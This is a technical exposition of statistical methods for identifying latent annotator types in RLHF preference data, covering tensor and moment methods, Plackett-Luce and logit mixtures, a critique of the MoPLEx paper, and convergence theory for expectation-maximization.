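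The failure comes from coding answers as $+1$ and $-1$. Linked answers are enough to identify these two types, as the section on identifiability explained, and here $P$ can be read off $M_2$ up to its sign, which only decides which group to call type 1.

The following repair is a derivation from the moment formulas and isn't part of Oh and Shah's theorem. Add one more coordinate, equal to 1, to every annotator's answers, as if everyone had been asked an extra question and had given the same reply. The outcome vectors become $(P,1)$ and $(-P,1)$, which are linearly independent whenever $P$ isn't zero. The enlarged second moment is

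$$\begin{pmatrix}M_2 & M_1\\ M_1^\top & 1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_1=\sum_k q_kP_k ,$$

and its new entries are just the average answers, so they require no new data. For the opposed types $M_1$ is zero, and the nonzero eigenvalues are $\lVert P\rVert^2$ and 1. Whitening sends the two types to $(1,1)$ and $(-1,1)$. After rescaling to length one these are perpendicular, each with weight 1.414, and the decomposition returns shares of 0.5 and the vectors $(P,1)$ and $(-P,1)$. The last coordinate should always come back as 1, which gives a free check on the result.

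Jain and Oh's original coding already contains this constant, because it records a binary answer as two numbers that always sum to 1, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the other. Their paper includes a crowdsourcing application with two equal and opposed groups, where the second moment has two nonzero singular values. Their theorem can therefore cover opposed types if everyone answers every question. For annotators who answer only some of the pairs, someone would need to redo Oh and Shah's proof with this coding.

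The constant coordinate also lets the algorithm identify annotators who click at random. Without it, their outcome vector is zero and adds nothing to $M_2$ or $M_3$. If 20% of annotators click at random and two ordinary types have 40% each, the original algorithm, run with two types, returns two correct outcome vectors with shares of 0.4 each, and the random group shows up only as the 0.2 missing from the total. With the added coordinate, that group becomes a third type with vector $(0,1)$.

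The method still fails for some populations, such as three types with vectors $P$, $0$ and $-P$. These vectors lie on a line even after a coordinate is added, so they span only two dimensions. Anandkumar and colleagues note that treating products of several observations as new observations can often restore the rank. Here, adding the products of two answers would separate the three types, but it would require up to six linked answers from each annotator.

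### Mallows mixtures

Tensor methods also work for a ranking model that has no rewards. In a Mallows model, each type has a central ranking, and the probability of any ranking is proportional to $\phi^d$, where $d$ is the number of pairs that it orders differently from the central ranking and $\phi$ is between 0 and 1. *Learning Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Awasthi et al., 2014) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm with a recovery guarantee for a mixture of two such types.

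"Learning Mixtures of Ranking Models" uses the top of each ranking, because average products of answers have no convenient formula in the Mallows model. Within a type, the probability that an item comes first is proportional to $\phi^{i-1}$, where $i$ is its place in the central ranking. The probabilities that three given items fill the top three places form a tensor with one component per type. The algorithm splits the items at random into three groups to avoid entries with a repeated item. When the tensor's rank is too low, the paper shows that the two types must have nearly equal $\phi$ and that one central ranking must be almost a cyclic shift of the other. The algorithm uses this structure to solve the low-rank case separately, so the paper's theorem needs no rank condition, unlike Oh and Shah's.

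### Evidence from data

Oh and Shah's paper contains no experiments, even on simulated answers, and apparently no one has published a test of the full algorithm on RLHF data. Some of its parts have been tested separately. Besides the NASCAR results, Negahban and colleagues tried RankCentrality on cricket matches and on a *Washington Post* poll about 67 political figures and institutions, where its ranking changed less than those of several other methods when they removed some of the comparisons. *Voting with the Graph* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning from AI feedback, includes RankCentrality in an ablation study, which covers only the ranking step. For the tensor power method, Anandkumar and colleagues report reasonable results on topic models of text after about a dozen iterations, even though the model didn't fit the data exactly.

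A fair test on RLHF data would need a design that allows for how rarely annotators compare responses to different prompts. The comparison graph splits into one piece per prompt, and RankCentrality can only score responses within a piece. If each prompt has two responses, each piece is a single pair, and RankCentrality has no other comparisons to combine with it. The tensor phase avoids this problem because it never uses the fact that two pairs share a response. Each member of a panel could answer a random selection from 100 pairs, each from a different prompt, and the algorithm would estimate how often each type prefers the first response in every pair. Scoring new responses would still require training a reward model for each type on those estimates, a step that Oh and Shah's guarantee doesn't cover.

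## Moment methods for rankings and choices among three or more responses

A ranking of four responses contains six comparisons by the same annotator, so the moment methods below do not need annotator identifiers. They need only one ranking, or one choice from a small set, per annotator. They solve equations that relate the frequencies of certain events to the unknown shares and rewards.

### Matching the frequencies of ranking events

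Zhao and colleagues use the generalized method of moments, a standard technique in econometrics for problems with more equations than unknowns. It looks for the parameters whose predicted averages come closest to the observed ones. Here the averages are frequencies of events in the rankings. Let $p_{ki}$ be the weight of response $i$ for type $k$, scaled so that each type's weights sum to 1. Then $p_{ki}$ is also the probability that type $k$ ranks response $i$ first, and

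$$\Pr(i\text{ first})=\sum_k q_k\,p_{ki},\qquad \Pr(i\text{ first},\,j\text{ second})=\sum_k q_k\,\frac{p_{ki}\,p_{kj}}{1-p_{ki}} .$$

They work out the method for two types and four responses, using 20 events of three kinds. The table gives an example of each kind for responses $y_3$ to $y_6$ of the running example, as if annotators ranked all four.

| Kind of event | Number | Example | Type 1 | Type 2 | Pooled |
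|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response comes first | 4 | $y_3$ first | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Two responses come first and second | 12 | $y_3$, then $y_4$ | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| A complete ranking | 4 | $y_3, y_4, y_5, y_6$ | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

A single Plackett-Luce model with the same first-place frequencies would predict 0.43 for "$y_3$, then $y_4$" instead of 0.33. The two values differ because 61% of the annotators who put $y_3$ first are of type 1, and annotators of that type are indifferent among the other three responses.

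The seven unknowns are one share, plus three free weights for each of the two types. The algorithm counts how often each event occurs, and a numerical optimizer searches for the seven values that minimize the sum of squared differences between observed and predicted frequencies. The four first-place frequencies are redundant, since each is the sum of three first-and-second frequencies, but keeping them improved accuracy in simulations. The complete rankings determine the types in some special cases where first and second places alone can't, such as when the types differ only over one response and treat the other three alike.

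Zhao and colleagues prove that the estimator is consistent, meaning it converges to the true parameters as the number of rankings grows, provided that every share and weight stays above some fixed positive number. The two types must also differ, because any share fits if they are identical. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it doesn't establish how many rankings are needed. It also assumes that the optimizer finds the global minimum, but in practice the optimizer can stop at a local one.

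Zhao and colleagues compared the method with a version of expectation-maximization that Gormley and Murphy had used on Irish election data. Over 2,000 simulated datasets of up to 2,000 rankings each, the moment method was much faster, and it was more accurate once a dataset had more than about 1,000 rankings. But they stopped expectation-maximization after 10 or 20 iterations to keep its running time comparable, and its error did not fall as the data grew, which suggests that it had not converged. The experiments therefore favour the moment method when computing time is short and fixed, but they don't show which method would be more accurate if both ran to completion. Zhao and colleagues also suggest starting expectation-maximization from the moment estimate.

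The main difficulty for RLHF is that every response has its own weights, so each prompt needs its own large sample of rankings of the same four responses, and nothing learned from one prompt carries over to the next. These methods also recover the types in arbitrary order for each prompt. Without annotator identifiers, types could be matched across prompts only by their shares, which wouldn't work if the shares were equal.

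### How long a ranking has to be

Zhao and colleagues also prove that a mixture of $K$ types is not identifiable from complete rankings of $n$ responses if $n\le 2K-1$. In their proof, they take all the responses but one to be equally good for every type. The only informative feature of a ranking is then the position of the remaining response, which gives too few frequencies to determine the types.

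For two types and three responses, their construction produces examples such as the following, where both types treat responses B and C as interchangeable. In one population, 70% of annotators rank response A first with probability 0.4 and 30% with probability 0.8. In another, 20% rank A first with probability 0.2 and 80% with probability 0.6. Both populations rank A first 52% of the time, second 29.3% and third 18.7%. Since B and C are interchangeable, each of the six possible rankings has the same probability in one population as in the other.

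Zhao and colleagues prove that two types are always identifiable with four responses, and they conjecture that $2K$ responses are enough for any $K$. Gormley and Murphy had earlier fitted four voting blocs to rankings of five candidates. Four types require eight, so a different set of blocs might fit those votes equally well.

If we allow exceptions of measure zero, much shorter rankings are enough to identify many types. For $n\ge6$ responses, the mixture is generically identifiable when the number of types $K$ is at most $\lfloor (n-2)/2\rfloor!$, which allows six types with eight responses and 24 types with ten. The proof divides the responses into three groups. Given the type, a Plackett-Luce ranking orders each group independently of the others, so one ranking provides three observations that are independent given the type. Generic identifiability then follows from the uniqueness of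 tensor decompositions.

The $2K-1$ bound applies only when each annotator gives one ranking of a fixed set of responses and the weights are unrestricted. Annotators who rank several sets provide more information, and so do known features that connect one prompt to another, as in the theorem of Fox and colleagues.

### Choices from two or three responses

Annotators find it easier to pick one favourite than to give a full ranking. Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins (2018), in *Learning a Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits*, gave the first polynomial-time algorithm that recovers two equally common types from such choices. It needs only choices from sets of two and three responses, which they call slates. Slates of two alone would not be enough, because the equal and opposed groups described earlier split every pair evenly.

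For three responses, the algorithm needs the choice frequencies on four slates: the three pairs and the full set. Chierichetti and colleagues prove that these frequencies determine both types' weights, up to swapping the types' labels. In the running example, $y_3$ beats $y_4$ with probability 0.7, $y_4$ beats $y_5$ with probability 0.7, and $y_3$ beats $y_5$ with probability 0.9. When shown all three, annotators choose $y_3$, $y_4$ and $y_5$ with probabilities 0.646, 0.282 and 0.072.

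One can solve for the types by guessing a single number. Suppose type 1 chooses $y_5$ from the three with probability 0.091. The two types average 0.072, so type 2 chooses it with probability 0.053. The frequency of $y_3$ against $y_4$ then fixes the probability of choosing $y_3$ at 0.818 for type 1 and 0.474 for type 2, and subtracting from 1 gives each type's probability of choosing $y_4$. These values also reproduce the other two pair frequencies, so the guess was right. A guess of 0.10 would imply that $y_4$ beats $y_5$ 75% of the time, which does not match the observed frequency.

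Longer lists require the algorithm to join many such solutions, each with its own arbitrary labels. It does this with two anchor responses whose relative weights differ between the types:

1. Pair up the responses, leaving one out, and solve each pair together with the one left out. This takes about $2n$ slates and, unless the types are identical, finds at least one suitable pair of anchors.
2. Solve each remaining response together with the two anchors, and use the anchors' relative weights to tell which type is which. This takes about $4n$ slates.

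The total is $6n+O(1)$ slates. In the running example, $y_3$ and $y_4$ would make good anchors, because type 1 prefers $y_3$ by nine to one and type 2 is indifferent. The pair $y_3$ and $y_5$ would make poor anchors, because both types prefer $y_3$ by nine to one.

Any algorithm that uses slates of at most $c$ responses needs at least order $n/c$ slates, since it must show every response at least once. For small slates, the adaptive algorithm, which chooses later slates after seeing earlier results, is therefore optimal up to a constant factor. If the designer must fix all the slates in advance, the lower bound rises to order $n^2/c^2$, because the types might disagree about only two responses, and annotators must see those two together to reveal whether the same type favours both. For 100 responses, the adaptive algorithm uses about 600 slates and the fixed design about 19,400.

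### What each slate costs in answers

These counts assume exact choice probabilities for each slate, but in practice the algorithm has to estimate them from many people's choices. Tang (2020), in *Learning an Arbitrary Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits*, shows that order $1/\varepsilon^2$ choices per slate give a relative error of about $\varepsilon$ in the weights, if the responses on a slate are comparably popular. The constant depends on how strongly the types affect the choice frequencies, and it can be large.

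In the running example, even if all three pair frequencies for $y_3$, $y_4$ and $y_5$ were already known exactly, estimating type 1's reward difference between $y_3$ and $y_4$ (2.20) with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 11,000 choices from the slate of three. If we knew who belonged to type 1, about 1,100 of their direct comparisons between $y_3$ and $y_4$ would be enough. A list of 100 responses can require nearly 150 slates of three. If all were as difficult as this one, they would take about 1.7 million choices, in addition to the pairwise comparisons.

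Chierichetti, Giacchini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Multinomial Logits in O(n log n) time*, prove that even without types, learning a single logit model to within $\varepsilon$ on all slates takes order $n\log n/\varepsilon^2$ sampled choices, and that no algorithm can improve on this rate. Learning two types can't take fewer choices in general, because a single logit is the case in which both types are the same.

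### Unequal shares

The algorithm for slates of two and three depends on the types having equal shares. Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins give a counterexample for shares of two-thirds and one-third, even when the analyst knows those shares. All responses but one have a weight of 1. In one population, the larger type gives the remaining response a weight of 4/9 and the smaller type gives it 64. In the other, the weights are 4 and 0. In both populations, annotators choose this response with probability 8/15 from any pair that includes it, and 4/9 from any slate of three that includes it. With a slate of four, the probabilities differ slightly, at 40.4% and 38.1%.

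Tang proves that such failures are rare. For known shares, he reduces the equations to quartic polynomials in one unknown and shows that two solutions can exist only when another polynomial, in the weights, is zero. One version of that polynomial has more than 400,000 terms. He conjectures that no failures occur with four or more responses, but this remains unproved.

Tang's algorithm for unequal shares makes a weaker assumption, that mixtures over some fixed number of responses are always identifiable. It then needs only $3n+O(1)$ slates, half as many as in the equal case, but each slate contains either the whole list or all but one response. No annotator can sensibly choose among 100 long answers. The types are also hard to estimate, because removing one of 100 comparable responses redistributes only about 1% of the choices, and the types can be detected only from where those choices go.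 Tang's sample bound is of order $n^3/\varepsilon^2$. When the shares are unknown, exceptions are still rare, but he leaves open how to estimate the shares efficiently.

### Lengthening rankings with generated responses

Most preference datasets have two to four responses per prompt, fewer than the $2K$ that the bound seems to demand for more than two types. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, a paper from August 2026, propose making the rankings longer without asking annotators for anything more. The base language model generates extra responses to each prompt, and the algorithm places them all, in no particular order, below the ones that the annotator ranked. If the annotator ranked $s$ responses in the order $y_1,\dots,y_s$, type $k$ gives the extended ranking the probability

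$$\prod_{t=1}^{s}\frac{e^{r_k(y_t)}}{\sum_{l=t}^{s}e^{r_k(y_l)}+Z_k},$$

where $Z_k$ is the sum of $e^{r_k(y)}$ over the generated responses. Each type has its own adapter, a small set of extra weights on a shared language model, and expectation-maximization fits the adapters and shares.

Scoring dozens of responses under every adapter takes a lot of compute, so MoPLEx computes a few scores exactly and uses their gradients to extrapolate the rest. On UltraFeedback, Li and colleagues report a squared relative error below 5% for this step, and the typical relative error is about 22% at the largest distances they tested. The approximation seems to do little harm, since using exact scores raised ranking accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.6%.

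Their synthetic test represents each response as a list of $K$ integers, and type $k$ ranks responses by the $k$-th integer. They trained a small language model on up to 100,000 rankings and measured how often it assigned a new ranking to the right type. With pairwise data and three or four types, the model did no better than chance, but longer rankings greatly improved its accuracy.

In this test, longer rankings can make the types easier to learn, but they also make each ranking easier to classify. If the integers are independent, even a perfect model could assign only 47% of single comparisons to the right one of four types, compared with 94% of rankings of four responses. Chance is 25%, so the pairwise model did fail to learn the types. But the $2K-1$ bound doesn't explain that failure, because the same integers recur from prompt to prompt. With rewards linear in the integers and no type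 opposed to another, pairwise data would be enough in principle. The training procedure may have contributed to the failure as much as the data did.

Li and colleagues also tested MoPLEx on two text datasets. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, and its four "types" are rating criteria such as helpfulness and honesty. PERSONA has pairs of responses, and the subset they used has 12 demographic profiles.

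| Accuracy (%) | UltraFeedback, types | UltraFeedback, rankings | PERSONA, types | PERSONA, rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25.0 | 50.0 | 8.3 | 50.0 |
| Best single model | – | 63.3 | – | 57.7 |
| Best earlier mixture | 27.2 | 60.6 | 19.6 | 53.2 |
| MoPLEx | 70.9 | 75.0 | 57.1 | 76.4 |

The generated responses account for only part of these large gains. Without them, MoPLEx still reached a ranking accuracy of 70.7% on UltraFeedback, despite having four responses for four types. The comparison with single models may also favor the mixture because, as the paper describes the evaluation, the mixture infers the type of a test ranking from that ranking and then uses the type's adapter to predict the same ranking.

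The 57.1% on PERSONA is too high to come from preferences alone. One comparison has two possible outcomes, so for any given pair a classifier can name at most two of the 12 profiles. If every profile saw the same kinds of prompts and responses, no method's accuracy could exceed $2/12$, or 16.7%. Presumably the text differs between profiles, and the model can recognize the profile from it. That could be useful in a product, but it violates the assumption that what annotators see doesn't depend on their type.

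### What the generated responses can identify

Li and colleagues support the method with a proposition that the mixture is identifiable if there are at least $K$ generated responses with distinct scores within each type and annotators rank at least two responses. The proposition concerns rankings in which any response, generated or not, may take one of the top places, but the procedure never produces such data. With two original and 24 generated responses, as in the main PERSONA setting, there are 650 ways to fill the first two places, and the procedure can record only two of them.

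The algorithm assigns the other 648 a frequency of zero without anyone having judged the generated responses. The annotator still contributes only one comparison. If each response has its own unrestricted weight, the likelihood is highest as $Z_k$ approaches zero, where the formula becomes the ordinary probability of the short ranking. Any two populations that the short rankings couldn't distinguish remain indistinguishable.

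Li and colleagues checked whether putting generated responses last is reasonable. They scored the generated responses with ranking models trained on each UltraFeedback criterion, and over 81% scored below the existing responses, with none in the top two. This is good evidence that the assumption is roughly right on that dataset, at least according to the trained models, though they acknowledge that exceptions occur. But even if the assumption held perfectly, these placements would not help identify the types, because they would be the same for every type. Disagreement between types about where the generated responses belong could help identify them, but the procedure rules it out.

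The proposition is also false as stated. Suppose three generated responses have first-place probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.20 for every type, and two original responses have probabilities $e$ and $0.6-e$. One population has two equally common types, with $e=0.2$ and $e=0.4$. Another has three types, with $e=0.1$, $0.3$ and $0.5$ and shares of 15/128, 98/128 and 15/128. Each of the 20 ways of filling the first two places has the same probability in both populations, because these probabilities depend only on the averages of $e$ and $1/(1-e)$, which are 0.3 and 1.458 in each. The example meets every condition of the proposition for $K=3$. The proof wrongly assumes that responses with different scores within a type must also have different scores across types. A version that allows exceptions of measure zero may well be true, but it would still require annotators to rank the generated responses.

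The gains more likely come from the generated responses acting as extra training examples, from which each adapter learns what a poor answer looks like. Their variety mattered, since on UltraFeedback, sampling more similar responses at a temperature of 0.5 gave a ranking accuracy of 70.9%, hardly better than using none. If annotators ranked a few generated responses on a random subset of prompts, their rankings would show whether types disagree about these responses and would replace the assumption with data.

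## Expectation-maximization: what it computes and when it converges

RLHF papers that fit latent types often use expectation-maximization (EM), as MoPLEx does. EM alternates between estimating which type each annotator belongs to and refitting each type's rewards to the annotators who probably belong to it. It doesn't need Gaussian features or linearly independent outcome vectors to run, and it works with any model that assigns probabilities to answers, including a neural network. But it needs a starting guess, and a bad guess can lead to poor estimates.

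### The two steps

Write $V_i$ for all of annotator $i$'s linked answers and $p_k(V_i)=\prod_j\Pr_k(\text{answer }j)$ for the probability that type $k$ would give them. If the types were known, with $z_{ik}=1$ when annotator $i$ is of type $k$ and 0 otherwise, the log-probability of the whole dataset would be

$$\sum_i\sum_k z_{ik}\big[\log q_k+\log p_k(V_i)\big].$$

The E-step replaces each unknown $z_{ik}$ by its expected value under the current estimates. By Bayes' rule, this is the responsibility

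$$\gamma_{ik}=\frac{q_k\,p_k(V_i)}{\sum_l q_l\,p_l(V_i)} .$$

The M-step then maximizes the sum. The shares and the rewards appear in separate terms, so it splits into

$$q_k=\frac1N\sum_i\gamma_{ik},\qquad r_k=\arg\max_r\sum_i\gamma_{ik}\sum_j\log\Pr\nolimits_r(\text{answer }j\text{ of annotator }i).$$

Each type's new share is its average responsibility, and its new rewards come from an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit in which annotator $i$'s answers have weight $\gamma_{ik}$. The chance that an annotator is shown a particular prompt cancels out of the responsibility if it doesn't depend on the annotator's type.

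In the running example, suppose the current estimates are the true ones and an annotator picks the first response on pairs 1 to 3. Type 1 does this with probability $0.9^3=0.729$ and type 2 with probability $0.5^3=0.125$, so the responsibility of type 1 is $0.729/0.854=0.854$. After one such answer it is $0.9/1.4=0.643$. The algorithm combines an annotator's answers by multiplying their probabilities under each type. Computing a responsibility for each answer separately would give 0.643 three times and lose most of the evidence.

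On the chain of six pairs, the M-step needs no optimizer, because each type's estimated probability that the first response in a pair wins is the weighted frequency with which it wins. When the compared pairs form loops, the M-step is a weighted logistic regression. Its objective is concave in the rewards, so a standard optimizer can find the maximum.

EM-DPO (Chidambaram et al.) replaces each type's reward model with a policy $\pi_k$ and uses $\beta\log\frac{\pi_k(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ as the reward. The M-step is then DPO with weighted annotators. The published pseudocode omits $\beta$ from the choice probabilities, although the derivation in the appendix includes it. An implementation should use the same $\beta$ in both steps, because with $\beta=0.1$, as in the experiments, omitting it from the E-step alone would multiply every reward difference by ten and push the responsibilities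 towards 0 or 1.

### Why the likelihood never falls

The quantity to maximize is the log-likelihood $\ell=\sum_i\log\sum_k q_kp_k(V_i)$, which is awkward because the sum over types is inside the logarithm. For any weights $\gamma_{ik}$ that sum to 1 for each annotator, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\log\sum_k q_kp_k(V_i)\;\ge\;\sum_k\gamma_{ik}\log\frac{q_kp_k(V_i)}{\gamma_{ik}} .$$

The two sides are equal when the weights are the responsibilities, so the E-step makes the right side equal to the log-likelihood at the current estimates. The M-step then maximizes the right side. The log-likelihood can't fall, because it is never below the right side.

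This argument needs less than a full maximization. Any M-step that raises the right side, summed over all annotators, will do.

EM never lowers the likelihood, but it may not reach the global maximum. In 1983, C. F. Jeff Wu proved that EM converges to a stationary point of the likelihood under mild continuity conditions, as Chandak and Dullerud (2026) recount in *Global convergence analysis of mixtures of Exponential densities*. A stationary point is where the likelihood's gradient is zero, so it could be the global maximum, another local maximum or a saddle point.

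Some versions of EM for rankings give up the guarantee to save time. The exact M-step for a Plackett-Luce mixture is slow, so researchers have replaced its objective with simpler ones. One treats all the pairwise comparisons within a ranking as if they were independent, and another matches weighted pairwise frequencies. Nguyen and Zhang solve the exact problem with a weighted random walk, similar to RankCentrality, which they repeat until it converges to the maximum. They tested the methods on rankings of 100 films, derived from MovieLens ratings after filling in the missing ones. Exact EM reached a test log-likelihood of −325.9 in about three hours. The independence approximation reached −329.6 in under eight hours, and frequency matching reached −331.5 in 137 hours. With only ten items to rank, the independence approximation was about 30 times faster than the exact method, but again slightly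 less accurate. Linked pairwise answers don't require this trade-off, because they are independent given the type, so treating them as independent gives the exact likelihood.

### Soft and hard assignment

EM as described uses soft assignment, giving each annotator a fractional weight in every type. A popular simplification assigns each annotator entirely to the most likely type and fits each type's model only to the annotators assigned to it. This is easier to implement with large reward models because each model trains on its own part of the data, but it produces different estimates from soft assignment, even with unlimited data.

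Suppose everyone in the running example has answered all six pairs once, and the current estimates are exactly right. Among annotators who gave the same set of answers $V$, the responsibility of type 1 equals the fraction who are actually type 1. Weighting by responsibility therefore gives the same frequencies as knowing the types, so a soft step leaves the estimates of 0.9 and 0.5 unchanged.

A hard step assigns annotators by the sign of $A-B$, where $A$ and $B$ count first responses on pairs 1 to 3 and on pairs 4 to 6, and breaks ties at random. The frequencies within the type 1 group are then 0.916 on pairs 1 to 3 and 0.484 on pairs 4 to 6. The step therefore moves the estimates away from the true values. The new estimates are a fixed point because they lead to the same assignment rule, so further hard steps change nothing. Type 1's estimated reward steps are now 2.39 and −0.07, instead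 of 2.20 and 0, which wrongly implies that annotators who care only about accuracy slightly prefer rudeness.

Hard assignment makes each group look too extreme because it reuses the answers that determined the groups. This is the opposite of the error in spectral grouping, where fresh answers made each group look too moderate. A type 1 annotator who happens to pick many polite responses ends up in the other group, so those who remain look more extreme than the type really is. The most misleading case is the population of coin-tossers from the spectral section. Its two spurious groups, with frequencies of 66% and 34%, are also a fixed point of hard assignment, so the algorithm would return two types where there are none.

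The bias shrinks quickly as each annotator gives more answers. With 24 answers each, four per pair, the hard-assignment fixed point is within 0.001 of the truth. Gaussian data show the same pattern. *The interplay of signal-to-noise ratio and variance misspecification in Gaussian mixtures* (2026) treats hard assignment as the limit of a likelihood fit that assumes too little noise. The estimated means stay close to the truth when the signal is strong but move away from it when the signal is weak, even with infinite data. In one example, k-means returned estimates that looked like noise while soft EM was accurate.

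*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu et al., 2024) uses hard assignment to learn its reward models, but leaves out the shares, placing each annotator in the type with the largest $p_k(V_i)$ rather than the largest $q_kp_k(V_i)$. This makes no difference when the types are equally common. But if type 1 made up 90% of the annotators in the running example, the rule would produce a type 2 group in which 60% of members were really of type 1, even starting from the true rewards. Including the shares would reduce that to 27%. The omission thus most harms the minority type, which MaxMin-RLHF is meant to protect.

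### Why identical types never separate

If two types start with the same rewards, they assign the same probability to any given set of answers. Each annotator's responsibilities then equal the type shares, so the two types' data weights differ only by a constant factor, and the M-step gives both types the same new rewards. In the running example, both types move in one step to the pooled fit, 0.7 on every pair, and stay there.

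EM-DPO's pseudocode starts this way, with $K$ copies of the same language model and equal shares. If followed literally with an exact M-step, it would never find any types. Chidambaram and colleagues say elsewhere that they start from a K-means assignment of the users, which breaks the symmetry. Random differences in training would also break it eventually, but nothing would then control which solution the algorithm moved towards.

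A small initial difference between the types can be enough for EM to move away from the pooled fit. Near that fit, one EM step multiplies the difference between the two types' choice probabilities by the covariance matrix of the answers, divided by the variance of one answer. With the values from the spectral section, each step multiplies the contrast between pairs 1 to 3 and pairs 4 to 6 by $1.64/0.84=1.95$, and the difference in the other five directions by $0.68/0.84=0.81$. EM therefore starts by repeating a version of the spectral calculation. The table shows EM's progress from a tiny initial contrast, with equal shares and unlimited data.

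| EM steps | Type 1, pairs 1–3 | Type 1, pairs 4–6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.710 | 0.690 |
| 2 | 0.737 | 0.663 |
| 4 | 0.817 | 0.583 |
| 6 | 0.888 | 0.512 |
| 8 | 0.899 | 0.501 |
| Truth | 0.900 | 0.500 |

With only one answer per annotator, the growth factor is exactly 1. Starting probabilities of 0.71 and 0.69 average to the observed 0.7, so EM stops immediately. It would also stop at 0.8 and 0.6, or at the true probabilities. When the data can't identify the types, EM returns its starting values without an error message.

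Eight steps are enough here partly because the starting shares are correct. Errors in the shares shrink much more slowly. The 60/40 population from the section on identifiability matches the true population in all averages of one or two answers, so the likelihood is nearly flat between the two. Close to the truth, an error roughly in the direction of the 60/40 population shrinks by only about 13% per step, so halving it would take five steps and reducing it tenfold would take 17. A likelihood that has nearly stopped rising is therefore weak evidence that the shares have settled.

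### What the convergence theorems cover

The best results are for mixed linear regression, where each person gives a numerical answer, such as a score, rather than a choice. *Global Convergence of the EM Algorithm* (Kwon, Qian and colleagues, 2018) studies two equally common types with weight vectors $b$ and $-b$, standard Gaussian features, and Gaussian noise of known variance. It proves that, with unlimited data, EM converges to the true weight vectors from a random start with probability one, and it extends the result to finite samples when EM uses fresh data at every step.

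The proof explains why earlier results were only local: a step does not always bring the estimate closer to $b$. Klusowski, Yang and Brinda (2017), in *Estimating the Coefficients of a Mixture of Two Linear Regressions*, had proved convergence from starts within a certain angle of $b$ and shown that from too wide an angle a step can increase the distance. Kwon and colleagues trace the problem to saddle points perpendicular to $b$. They track the angle instead of the distance, because the angle shrinks at every step unless the start is exactly perpendicular to $b$. A random start in 4,096 dimensions is nearly perpendicular, typically with a cosine of only about 1/64, but the number of steps needed to leave the nearly perpendicular region grows only with the logarithm of the dimension.

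This population is the opposed-groups example, for which single binary answers give no information. Numerical answers do, because the size of a score shows how strongly someone feels, even if its sign could have come from either group. The most complete theorem about EM therefore covers a population that EM could not recover from anonymous comparisons.

For more than two types, the guarantees become local. Kwon and Caramanis (2019), in *EM Converges for a Mixture of Many Linear Regressions*, prove that EM converges for any number of types $K$ under three conditions, stated here for shares of similar size and without logarithmic factors:

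- The distance between any two types' weight vectors is at least of order $K$ times the noise.
- Every starting vector is within about $1/K$ of that distance from the true one.
- Every starting share is within 50% of the true share.

Under these conditions, the error shrinks by a constant factor per step, and reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ in $d$ dimensions takes about $K^2d/\varepsilon^2$ fresh answers per step. The strong signal ensures that most answers would be easy to assign if the types were known. In the running example, a single binary answer is never that easy to assign, and the best rule misclassifies 30% of annotators. For preference data, the natural counterpart to a strong signal would be enough linked answers to classify most annotators, but the theorem doesn't extend to that case.

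The requirement for a close start can't simply be dropped. Both papers cite a result showing that, for mixtures of three Gaussians, EM from a random start can get stuck at a bad local maximum. Typically, two of the estimated components share one true cluster while the third covers the other two. Similarly, if three types care about accuracy, tone and brevity respectively, two estimated types might split the accuracy group while the third describes a blend of tone and brevity. To correct this, one of the two would have to move to the tone or brevity group, and the likelihood would have to fall on the way.

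There is little theory on EM outside the Gaussian setting. *Global Convergence of Least Squares EM for Demixing Two Log-Concave Densities*, a 2019 paper, proves that a variant of EM converges globally for mixtures of two log-concave, rotation-invariant densities. Chandak and Dullerud write that there is "almost no literature on non-Gaussian mixture models". Their own theorem covers only an equal mixture of two exponential distributions whose means have a known ratio, leaving one unknown parameter, and it guarantees convergence only when that ratio is below about 11.5. None of these results covers binary answers.

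### Logistic and Bradley-Terry mixtures

Fruytier, Mokhtari and Sanghavi (2024) prove the closest theorem for binary answers in *Learning Mixtures of Experts with EM*. In a mixture of experts, a "gate" selects at random which of several models produces the answer, with probabilities that depend on the features. For two logistic models with opposite weight vectors, they prove that an EM step is the same as a step of mirror descent, a relative of gradient descent that measures step size by the change in the model's probabilities rather than in its parameters. If EM starts in a region around the truth where the likelihood is curved enough, it converges at a linear rate, meaning that the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. They relate whether this region exists to the strength of the signal.

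A logistic model of a feature difference is a Bradley-Terry model, so the theorem is relevant to RLHF, but its curvature condition can fail in the usual RLHF model. There, prompts are assigned at random and are independent of the annotator's type, which corresponds to a gate that ignores the features. With two opposite models and an even split, both answers to every comparison are then equally likely, the likelihood is flat, and the condition fails. The theorem is more relevant when users write their own prompts and the topic helps to predict their type. Even then, it assumes that a new type is drawn for every answer, so it does not use the link between answers from the same annotator.

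*RE-PO* (2025) uses EM to estimate how reliable each annotator is, treating each recorded preference as either correct or flipped. It proves that the estimated reliability converges to the true one from any starting point if the preference model is already correct and every step uses all the data. This problem is easy because each preference's log-likelihood is the logarithm of a linear function of the reliability, and so is concave. With the rewards fixed, $\log\sum_kq_kp_k(V_i)$ is also concave in the shares $q_k$, so the shares of known types can be estimated too. Latent-type models are harder because they require learning the rewards at the same time.

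For mixtures of Plackett-Luce models, Nguyen and Zhang point to general results under which EM converges to the true parameters if it starts close enough to them and the signal is strong enough. They leave open how close the starting point must be. No published theorem seems to establish this for a Bradley-Terry mixture with linked answers, or to prove global convergence even for two types.

### Starting from a spectral or tensor estimate

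The theorems require EM to start close to the true parameters, and a method that needs no starting guess, such as a tensor method, can provide that start. Kwon and Caramanis describe this as common practice for mixed regression. The error of a tensor estimate tends to grow with the size of the weight vectors or the distances between them, whereas the error of EM, once it is close enough, depends only on the noise. A rough tensor estimate followed by EM therefore needs less data than a precise tensor estimate alone.

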